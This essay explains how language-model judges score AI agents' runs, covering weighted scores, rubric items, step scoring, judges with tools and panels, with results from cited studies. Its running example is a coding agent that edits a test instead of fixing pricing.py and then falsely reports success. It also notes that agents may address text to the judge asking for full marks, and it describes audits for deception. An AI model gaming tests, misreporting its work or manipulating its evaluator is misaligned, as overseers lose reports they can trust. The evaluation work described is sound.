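score = Σ (value × probability)

The sum runs over every allowed score, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a judge scores two reports from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

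| Report | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 4 | 3.78 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 |

For report A, the sum is 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.14 = 3.78. At temperature 0 both reports would get a 4, but the weighted scores show that the judge's probabilities leaned towards a higher score for B.

The idea was part of *G-EVAL*, the form-filling method from 2023, and several later papers used it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested it more systematically, by having judges identify which of two answers people preferred. The weighted score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without writing an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, from 84.0%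 to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the weighted score was right on 72% of those. Widening the scale to 99 points didn't reduce the ties, which rose to 20%, as one would expect if the judge keeps using the same few numbers.

Asking for an explanation first made the weighted score less useful. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, the typical spread of the probabilities shrank from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. Once a judge has written that the agent never edited `pricing.py`, it will put almost all its probability on 1, so the weighted score will nearly equal the most likely score. Leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used weighted scores for one or two answers.

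This seems to conflict with the advice to let a judge reason before it scores, but the size of the gain depended on the model. When the judge scored each RewardBench answer separately, leaving out the explanation raised GPT-4o's weighted accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.0%, while Llama gained 6.6 points. The judges were also reading short answers, not long transcripts, and the paper tried only one style of explanation for each type of judgment. For an agent's run, careful reading is probably worth more than a wide spread of probabilities. A developer who wants both can run the judge several times with its reasoning and average the scores, which also works when the provider doesn't return token probabilities.

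A weighted score is still an average, so it treats the steps between levels as equal. It can also hide a split between high and low scores. If a judge gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, the weighted score is 3, even though the judge gave 3 a probability of 0. Reviewing that transcript again is more useful than recording a 3.

### When 85 becomes 8

The formula assumes each score is a single token, but some models write numbers one digit at a time. Nadaf considered using weighted scores for a judge that rated coherence from 0 to 100, but a check on the live model showed that its first token was always a single digit. Software that looked only at that token would have read a score of 85 as 8.

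The experiment required a coherence score of at least 50, so the software would have rejected every response without raising an error. Nadaf found the problem before scoring anything and used schema-constrained decoding to get the complete number.

A correct calculation has to multiply the probabilities of the digits:

P(85) = P(first digit is 8) × P(second digit is 5, given that the first is 8)

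If the first digit is certain to be 8, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, the weighted score is 85 × 0.7 + 88 × 0.3 = 85.9. When the first digit is uncertain, the developer needs the second digit's probabilities after each plausible first digit, but a single response gives them only for the first digit the judge wrote.

A 0–10 scale can fail in the same way, because a 10 may begin with the token "1" and be counted as one of the worst scores. Scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 avoid this because each score is one digit. Before using any weighted score, a developer should print the judge's first few tokens for an excellent piece of work and check that the software reads the same score a person would.

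## What the judge must see to score an agent

On the five-level scale for the discount case, a 5 means the shop charges the right price for every basket with a discount. Even with a scale this well defined, the judge has to guess at the score unless its prompt contains evidence of what the shop charges.

### The report, the actions and the result

A developer can score what an agent said, what it did, or what state it left behind. In the discount case, the agent said it had fixed the bug, but it edited a test and left `pricing.py` unchanged. The table shows the scores a judge would probably give with different evidence. A diff lists the lines that changed in each file during the run.

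| What the judge sees | Task completion | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final report only | 5 if it takes the report at face value, otherwise "cannot tell" | The same |
| Full transcript | 1 | 1 |
| Full transcript and code diff | 1 | 1 |

The diff doesn't change the scores here because entry 4 already describes the edit. If entry 4 recorded only that the agent ran a script called `fix.py`, the transcript would contain a script, a passing test run and a confident report, and a judge might well give it a 4 or 5. The diff would show that the only changed line was in the test file.

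A diff alone shows the altered test but not whether the agent ran the tests afterwards, so the judge couldn't check the claim that all 12 pass. If the agent had edited `pricing.py`, the new price might not appear in either the transcript or the diff, and the judge would have to work it out by reading or running the code.

Adding evidence doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues gave judges of office tasks a screenshot, a structured text description of the screen, or both. Both worked best for Excel, but the screenshot alone worked best for Word. More evidence can also mean more text written by the agent, which the agent can use to try to influence the judge, for example by telling it to give full marks.

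### When a fluent account passes for success

Over-crediting is the error of taking a fluent account of success for success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce it by having a model rewrite the judge's rubric in response to the judge's mistakes. They used runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A program there compares the final database with the correct one, so the researchers knew which runs had really succeeded. Their method has four steps:

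1. A judge with a generic rubric scores a few runs from a training set of 85.
2. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success and failure.
3. The software tries each new rubric on 26 other runs and, after repeating the process, keeps the best one.
4. The judge applies that rubric, without further changes, to 62 runs on new tasks.

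The resulting rubric had five criteria. One required the agent to fulfil the request with the user's explicit confirmation, and another required it to call its tools without errors. The same small model, Qwen2.5 7B, served as agent and judge. Of the 62 test runs, 52 had failed and 10 had succeeded:

| Judge's instructions | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 |
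| Generic rubric and four labelled example runs | 17 of 52 | 3 of 10 |
| Rewritten rubric | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 |

The false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a drop of one third, although the paper describes it as "about half as often". The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, and the rewritten one produced the correct verdict each time. In one of these runs, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

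Three runs are too few to establish an improvement. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same one with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. The judge was poor with either rubric. With the rewritten one, six of the eight runs it passed had failed. On a second benchmark, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs. Quinn and colleagues leave open whether a stronger judge would benefit from the rewritten rubric.

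The clearest result is that adding four labelled runs as examples to the generic rubric nearly doubled the false passes. A developer who adds examples to a judge's prompt should therefore check that the examples don't make the judge more lenient.

Another precaution is to show the judge the agent's final report only when it scores report accuracy, not when it scores task completion. This would reduce over-crediting but not rule it out, because the agent may also claim success in earlier messages.

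### Planting known faults in a transcript

A developer can test whether a judge reads the evidence by damaging a good transcript on purpose. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes software that starts with a correct run, plants one fault, and asks the judge which version is better. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the undamaged version is the right answer. The software can plant nine faults, illustrated here with an agent that really did fix the discount:

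| Planted fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | The agent opens `yp.gnicirp` instead of `pricing.py` |
| Wrong tool | It calls the test tool where it had called the editing tool |
| Invented tool | It calls `verify_discount`, which doesn't exist |
| Missing argument | It edits a file without naming the file |
| Meaningless extra argument | It runs the tests with the setting `colour=7` |
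| Missing step | The reasoning that located the bug is gone |
| Altered tool result | The output "12 passed" becomes a garbled string |
| Early ending | The transcript stops halfway |
| Padding | The agent repeats steps that add nothing |

Padding a transcript makes it longer and worse, which tests whether the judge prefers long transcripts. Putting a wrong argument in a tool call tests whether the judge reads the details of the call or only the surrounding text.

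KC offers two transcript formats, a compact list of tool calls with their results and a full version that includes the agent's thoughts. The compact format is cheaper and leaves out much of the agent's persuasive text, but it can also hide a fault. If the fault is a missing step that contained only reasoning, the original and altered transcripts look identical in compact form. Some of the faults are also debatable, because a transcript with one fewer reasoning step isn't clearly worse, and an altered tool result may look like a fault in the tool rather than the agent.

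The paper reports results only for plain text, not transcripts, and only from a single 7B judge, which preferred padded answers in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. So the nine faults are useful as a checklist, but the paper doesn't show how often judges miss them.

### Turning a task into rubric items

A judge can overlook a detail more easily when it gives one score to a whole run. The alternative is to split the task into rubric items, each of which states one thing that must be true of a good run. The judge passes or fails each item, and ordinary code combines the results:

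score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

Here s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the weights w add up to 1. A stricter measure, the all-items pass rate, counts a run as a pass only if it passes every item. This table shows both measures for three agents in the discount case. Agent A is from the original transcript. Agent B fixes the bug but claims to have added a test it never wrote, and agent C makes no mistakes.

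| Rubric item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pricing.py` takes the discount off exactly once | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The existing tests still expect the right prices | 0.2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The agent ran all the tests after its last edit | 0.1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every claim in the final report is true | 0.2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Weighted score** | | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
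| **All items passed** | | No | No | Yes |

The average weighted score is 1.9/3, or 63%, while the all-items pass rate is 1/3, or 33%. The weighted score gives agent B credit for a good repair with a flawed report. But very different runs can get the same total. An agent that passes only the first item scores 0.5, and so does an honest, careful agent that passes every item except the first. If a repair is essential, the developer should report that item separately or make it a condition for any credit.

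*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures for agents that act as personal assistants on a simulated computer. Its 184 tasks include sending a friend money after checking that she is in the user's contacts. Each task has 3 to 13 rubric items, for a total of 1,191. A coding agent drafted the items, and at least two of the researchers reviewed each task, partly to confirm that a judge could check every item from a screenshot.

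The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, evaluates each item in a separate call. It receives the task, that item, the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot in order. Its instructions are to ignore all other requirements, rely on what the actions and screenshots show, and fail the item if a later step undid the work.

Scoring each item in a separate call keeps the verdict on one item from influencing the next, but the judge has to read the transcript each time. For a 40,000-token transcript and four items, that means 160,000 input tokens instead of 40,000, although many providers charge less for repeated text.

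Jang and colleagues found large gaps between the two measures:

| Agent | Average weighted score | Tasks with all items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% |

Qwen 3.5 35B's weighted score is only six points below GPT-5.4 mini's, but GPT-5.4 mini fully completes two and a half times as many tasks. Comparing the two measures also indicates that Opus's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If Opus passed each item independently with probability 0.818, it would pass all 6.5 items of an average task only about 27% of the time, but the actual figure is twice that. One reason for the concentration is that an agent fails every item that depends on an application it never opens.

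The wording of an item determines which evidence counts. The two Claude agents sometimes read an application's data through a script instead of opening the application. That is enough for an item that asks for the right answer, but the judge failed an agent that did this when the item required it to open three project boards. A developer who cares only about the result should write an item that asks only for the result.

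The all-items rate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a run is flawless and the judge passes each item with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The run then passes every item on a four-item rubric with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. On a 13-item rubric, the probability falls to 51%. For long rubrics, agreement between judges and people on individual items therefore needs to be very high before the all-items rate is trustworthy.

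### Scoring the steps of a long run

An outcome check gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first stage of a task and to one that fails at the ninth. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps along the way. It splits 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent has to create a spreadsheet before it can add a chart. For every step, the judge has to identify which subgoal the agent is working on and decide whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal.

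The first design asked the judge separately about every combination of step and subgoal. A typical run has about 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so the first question alone required roughly 500 calls. The second design used one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted, so the calls had to run one after another. The final design puts the whole run in a single call, which can include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large.

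People labelled the same steps, and a second person labelled each run independently before seeing the first person's work. The table compares this second person and the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with the first person's labels. The measure is based on F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it finds):

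F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang and colleagues average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | Best judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

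Over whole runs, the judge correctly determined whether the agent completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the second person's 95.6%. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. It answered "not feasible" 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. A developer who relied on this judge would blame agents for failing at things they couldn't have done. Wang and colleagues use people's decisions about feasibility for the benchmark's own scores.

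Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, or 82 cents each, while human annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. The step labels also show wasted steps that an outcome check would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal.

A judge can also score steps while the agent is still working, using only what the agent has seen so far. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges this way on customer service and data analysis tasks. The judge read the transcript up to each step, wrote a short critique and said whether the step contained an error. Experts who could see the whole run then reviewed the errors the judge flagged. For the strongest judge, they agreed with the location of about 88% of these errors, but with both the location and the explanation for only about 65%.

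The judge raised some false alarms by judging too early and flagging reasonable intermediate steps. In the discount case, a judge that stopped at entry 4 could object to the edited test but couldn't know whether the agent would later restore it. The experts reviewed only flagged errors, so the 88% doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

### Judges that run checks

Some evidence isn't in the transcript at all. You and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap: the state of files, databases or web pages that the transcript doesn't record, and outside facts that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a medicine. A judge with tools can look for both. You and colleagues describe its work as a loop:

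- aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ): the judge chooses a check, aₜ, based on what it knows so far, sₜ.
- oₜ = Ω(aₜ): the check returns a result, oₜ.
- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ): the judge adds the result to what it knows.
- ŷ = g(s_T): after the last check, it gives a verdict, ŷ.

In the discount case, the first check might be to open `pricing.py`, which shows that the code still takes the discount off twice. The second might be to run the shop's code on a basket worth 100.00, which returns 81.00. The judge can then give a 1 for task completion without relying on the agent's account. Asking several judges the same question and counting their votes doesn't meet this definition, because it produces no new evidence.

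Shi and colleagues measured how much tools help a judge by giving the same judges, with and without tools, 516 results and transcripts from search, file, database and office tasks. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 66.7 on a set in which half the runs succeeded.

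The gains also varied a lot between tasks. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, without tools and then with them:

| Task | F1 | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 | 14.3% → 15.9% | 66.7% → 28.6% |
| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 | 36.8% → 8.8% | 35.1% → 24.6% |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 42.3% → 38.0% | 34.5% → 25.3% |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 45.9% → 34.6% | 26.2% → 29.1% |

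Giving the judge tools helped most for PowerPoint, and the gain came entirely from failing fewer successful runs. Without tools, the judge had failed two thirds of those runs, presumably because it couldn't see the finished slides. For Excel, tools sharply reduced false passes. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, it passed about half of the failed file runs with or without tools.

Tools can even make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. GPT-5 mini scored 60.8 on broad web searches without tools, but 51.1 when the researchers ran it with tools in different agent software. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges of this kind on benchmarks of human preferences.

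A judge can gather the evidence it needs and still score an agent wrongly. When DeepSeek judged file tasks, its errors rarely came from failing to use a tool. In about 56% of them it misread what the tool returned, and in about 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each outside. The judge compared all the files, found the seven pairs, and noted that the task, read strictly, required moving both copies, but it still accepted the agent's version as "defensible".

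Running checks is also expensive. Shi and colleagues describe the cost as substantially higher but give no price, and they tested only two models with tools on the full benchmark. For the file, database and office tasks, they had to replay the agent's actions to rebuild the final state before the judge could inspect it. Each office run needed its own cloud machine. The judge should work on a copy like this because some checks would do harm in a live system, such as issuing a real refund just to grade an agent, which Quinn and colleagues warn against.

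It is cheaper to run the obvious checks beforehand and add the results to the prompt. For the discount case, a script could restore the original tests, run them on the agent's code, and attach the output and the diff. A judge without tools would then have almost everything it needs. Tools are more useful when the developer can't predict what to check, as in a research report with dozens of cited facts.

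### Safety audits

Safety researchers also use judges to look for behaviour that isn't part of any task, such as deception. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses three models. An auditor plays the user and invents the results of tool calls, a target model responds, and a judge scores the finished transcript. The judge also receives descriptions of a few dozen behaviours, such as deceiving the user, flattering them and trying to escape oversight. It returns a summary, a list of notable passages and a score from 1 to 10 for each behaviour.

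The auditor invents the tool results, so there is usually no real database or file to check. A judge that only reads the transcript therefore misses less than it would with a coding agent. It still has to track which model wrote each message, because a threat written by the auditor is not evidence about the target.

Averages are less useful in these audits than in task scoring. If a model deceives the user in 2 of 100 transcripts, and the judge gives those two a 9 and the rest a 1, the average is only 1.16. The two transcripts matter more than the average, and a researcher can start reading at the passages the judge picked out.

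## How strong the judge should be

Developers usually want a judge that is "stronger" than the agent, which can mean three things. The judge may be better at the task, so that it could have fixed `pricing.py` itself. It may be better at telling good work from bad, so that it reliably scores a real repair higher than a faked one. Or it may be more consistent, so that its scores change less when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of two answers.

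A developer who picks the top model on a leaderboard gets one that does tasks well and hopes that it also judges well. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Checking work takes some of the same skill as doing it.
2. A model with more general skill also has more skill at judging.
3. A judge's errors shrink as its skill grows.

All three are partly true, but each has exceptions that affect the choice of judge.

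### Judges that don't know the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can mark answers to questions that it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and human annotators marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

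The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and an expert each pass half of the answers at random, they will agree on 50% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table shows each judge's kappa when it marked one answer at a time with no correct answer to compare it with:

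| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On questions that Phi 4 had answered incorrectly, its verdicts were almost unrelated to the experts'. Yi was the only judge for which the difference between questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly was within the margin of error, and it judged badly on both.

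GPT-4o judged the questions in the last column poorly mainly because it didn't know the answers. When it received an expert's answer to the questions it had got wrong, its kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81. Those questions may also have been harder to mark. Being able to answer a question wasn't enough to judge it well, though, since no kappa in the table is above 0.61.

These are older models, and a current judge would do better on the same questions. The pattern probably still holds for harder ones.

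Some checks, such as noticing that entry 4 changes a test, take far less skill than the task itself. Patel and colleagues rely on this difference in *GIM*, where five fairly small judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, mark answers from stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The narrow criteria make this possible, but writing and reviewing each problem, with its answer and criteria, took experts about 11 hours, or roughly 9,000 hours for the whole benchmark.

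### How well general skill carries over

Kim and colleagues tested 17 judges on answers that GPT-5 mini had given to science and competition mathematics questions. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could check whether each judge gave higher scores to the correct ones. Their measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tie counts as half:

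AUROC = P(s_correct > s_incorrect) + ½ P(s_correct = s_incorrect)

Suppose three correct answers score 5, 5 and 4, and two incorrect ones score 4 and 1. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in five and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

The table shows ten of the judges. The third column gives the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, out of 100. The last column shows how many scores moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48.

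| Judge | AUROC | Score difference | Scores that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 75.1 | 12.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.930 | 82.9 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.913 | 69.3 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.907 | 80.8 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 23.9 | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 33.9 | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.875 | 31.3 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.841 | 37.8 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.841 | 48.9 | 15.7% |
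| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 11.2 | 99.1% |

More capable models were generally better at telling right answers from wrong ones and steadier when the scale changed, but there were exceptions. Qwen3 8B had the same AUROC as Qwen3 32B and was steadier. Gemma 3 27B's AUROC was almost the same as Gemma 3 4B's. The steadiest judge, Qwen3.7 Plus, was not the best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge with a high AUROC can still be awkward to use. Llama 3.1 70B usually scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones, but on average by only 24 points out of 100. A developer using a fixed pass mark would have to set it carefully for that judge and reset it whenever the scale changed.

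The test was also easier than judging usually is, because the judge's prompt included the correct answer where one was available. These figures therefore probably measure how well a judge compares an answer with a known one. Without the correct answer, the weaker judges would presumably have fallen further behind.

### Steadiness is not one ability

A judge can be consistent in one respect but not in another. Feng and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of two answers failed to reverse the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of their thirteen judges, with 7.2% inconsistent pairs on the easier comparisons and 25.0% on the harder ones. The small Qwen3 4B, at 38.8% on the harder pairs, was more consistent than both GPT-5 Chat, at 43.6%, and the larger Qwen3 30B.

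They also checked whether a judge that scored two answers separately would rank them the same way when comparing them directly. On the harder pairs, the two rankings matched in only 32.5% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was the least consistent judge when the answers were swapped. Developers should therefore test the kind of consistency their evaluation needs. If the judge gives agents pointwise scores, its reaction to swapped answers is only indirect evidence of how consistent those scores are.

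People are also inconsistent on this test. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different graduate students, who disagreed on 33.2% of the harder pairs. That rate is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it partly reflects differences of opinion between the students.

Instead of using a larger model, a developer can train one specifically to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often prefer such judges to prompted frontier models because they perform better at a smaller size and resist common biases. Feng and colleagues found less favourable results. Five of the six specialised judges they tested were more consistent than the models they came from, but the sixth, JudgeLRM 3B, was less consistent. The best of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was still inconsistent on 44.0% of the harder pairs. A specialised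 judge makes most sense when the developer has many labelled examples of the task and expects it to stay the same.

### Kinship between the judge and the agent

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own work. A judge may score its own answers highly because they are good, so a test for self-preference has to control for quality. Krumdick and colleagues could do this because people had already marked the answers. On average, judges passed a larger share of their own incorrect answers than of other models'. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer, or only one it wrote itself.

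A judge can overrate its own work without recognising the work as its own. If a model wrongly applies discounts after tax, it will make that mistake as an agent and accept it as a judge. Different models can share the same error, so a judge that never marks its own work can still miss it.

Sharing the agent's mistakes can matter more than the difference in skill between two judges. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and a judge misses a failure whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judge A would fail 15 of the tasks itself, and on 12 of those it would make the same mistake as the agent. Judge B is weaker and would fail 30, but it would make the same mistake as the agent on only 6. Judge A therefore catches 8 of the agent's 20 failures, and judge B catches 14. Judge B isn't necessarily better overall, because it may also reject more of the successful runs.

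Preference leakage is a related problem that comes from training. Suppose a developer trains a small coding agent on reports written by a large model, then uses that model as the judge. The agent has learned to write like the judge, and the judge may score it higher for the resemblance. The same can happen if the judge's scores served as the agent's training reward, or if both models learned from a third model's text.

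Using a more capable judge doesn't remove any of these problems. It will make fewer mistakes, but the share that the agent also makes won't necessarily fall, and the remaining errors of two very capable models may well be on the same hard tasks. A capable judge can also strongly favor its own style. And since developers often train smaller models on the output of the best ones, a leading model may judge more agents trained on its own output than an obscure model would.

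Using a judge from the same model family as the agents can also make the judge's faults hard to interpret. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), every agent and judge came from one family, so the researchers could not tell whether the faults they found were common to judges in general or specific to that family. A model had also labelled 39 of the 54 code directories in their main comparison, after calibration against human experts. The researchers say the most valuable next step is to repeat the study with a second family.

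The practical remedy is to have a second judge from another company score a sample of the runs. If one agent's scores drop much more than the others' under the second judge, a likely reason is that the agent and the first judge use related models. This test can miss errors that both judges share.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes/no questions by comparing an agent's answers with its own, and only 60 of the judge's answers are right. Agent A gets the same 60 questions right and 10 more, while agent B gets the same 60 right and 20 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so A scores 90% and B scores 80%, although B answered more questions correctly.

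Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this always happens on questions with two possible answers if every agent correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but the problem also occurs in practice. When Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, replaced the correct ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably.

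A developer can correct a biased judge by having people label a random sample of runs and measuring how far the judge is off. The main theorem in the paper limits how much the judge can then contribute. Let b be the share of runs in which the agent really succeeds, a the share in which the judge's pass/fail verdict is right, and ρ the correlation between the verdicts and the true results. Then:

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

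Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for any unbiased method of combining the two sources, n human labels plus the judge's verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. With ρ² at 0.5 or less, this is at most 2n. The judge can halve the number of labels needed, but it can't do better than that, even if it scores a million runs.

A judge that meets the condition a ≤ b is no more accurate than a program that passes every run without reading it. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, that program is right 90% of the time.

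For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the judge passes 810 of those and 20 of the 100 failures. It is right 89% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.31, so 100 human labels become worth at most 145. A judge that passed 800 of the successes and none of the failures would be right 90% of the time and would raise that limit to 180. The calculation is the same for agents that usually fail, because swapping "pass" and "fail" leaves ρ² unchanged.

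The clearest case for a stronger judge is that the maximum gain from using it grows as it makes fewer errors. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the agent, where ε is at most 1, each label can be worth up to 2/ε labels used without a judge. That is up to four labels if the judge makes half as many errors as the agent, and up to eight if it makes a quarter as many.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass/fail scores, the gain stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped on MMLU, but the gain still stayed below two for models close to the judge's level.

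A judge with a high agreement rate may still save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such cases exist for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%. A program that passes every run is close to such a case, because its verdicts contain no information about which runs failed, however often they are right.

### One strong judge, a panel or a cheap first pass

Judging a long computer-use run with a GPT-5.6 model cost Wang and colleagues about 82 cents in *OSWorld-Pro*. Text transcripts without hundreds of screenshots should cost less, but the figure is a useful upper end. Suppose a small judge costs a twentieth as much, or 4.1 cents per run. For 1,000 runs, the developer has three main choices:

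| Set-up | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One strong judge for every run | 1,000 × $0.82 | $820 |
| A panel of five small judges | 5 × 1,000 × $0.041 | $205 |
| One small judge, with the hardest 20% passed up to the strong one | 1,000 × $0.041 + 200 × $0.82 | $205 |

If the strong judge costs r times as much as a small one, a panel of k small judges costs k/r as much as the strong judge. Scoring every run with one small judge and passing a share e of them to the strong judge costs 1/r + e as much. With r = 20, a panel of five and a 20% share both cost a quarter as much as using the strong judge on every run, so the choice between them depends on accuracy.

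A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such judges, it is right 94% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

The measured gains are small. Feng and colleagues built one panel from three strong models and one from three weaker models. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs:

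| Comparisons | Best weak judge | Weak panel | Best strong judge | Strong panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 13.3% | 11.6% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Harder | 41.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 24.5% |

A single strong judge was far more consistent than three weak ones voting. Having several copies of a model debate usually made verdicts less consistent. With Qwen3 4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent verdicts on the harder pairs from 38.6% to 65.1%.

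The panel in *GIM* looks better, though on a different measure. The average correlation between its five judges was 0.919 for scores on individual answers and 0.996 for estimates of the models' overall ability. After a correction for leniency, each judge alone ranked every model within three places of its rank from all five together. So a panel may be unnecessary for ranking models once someone has estimated how lenient each judge is. But close agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, especially since three of the five judges came from Google.

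Panels can also use more tokens than the models they judge. In *GIM*, one model setting uses about 56 million tokens to answer the problems five times, and one judge uses about 20 million to mark the answers. If all five judges used that many, marking would take about 100 million tokens.

Escalating hard cases to the strong judge works only if the small judge can identify them. Suppose the small judge would misjudge 15 of 100 runs, and it escalates 20 runs, of which the strong judge misjudges 2. If those 20 include 10 of the 15 runs the small judge would get wrong, 7 errors remain in total. If the small judge picks the 20 at random, they will include only about 3 of those runs, and about 14 errors will remain. Good signals for escalating a run include a "cannot tell" verdict, a score near the pass mark, and a conflict between the verdict and the test results. These signals will probably miss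 cases where the small judge confidently accepts a false report.

This set-up can also make comparisons between agents unfair. If one agent writes confusing transcripts, the strong judge will score more of its runs, and it may be harsher than the small judge. Dorner and colleagues raise a similar concern about judges that abstain when unsure. The developer should send the strong judge a random sample of the runs that the small judge kept, to measure how much the two differ in leniency and to find mistakes the small judge made confidently.

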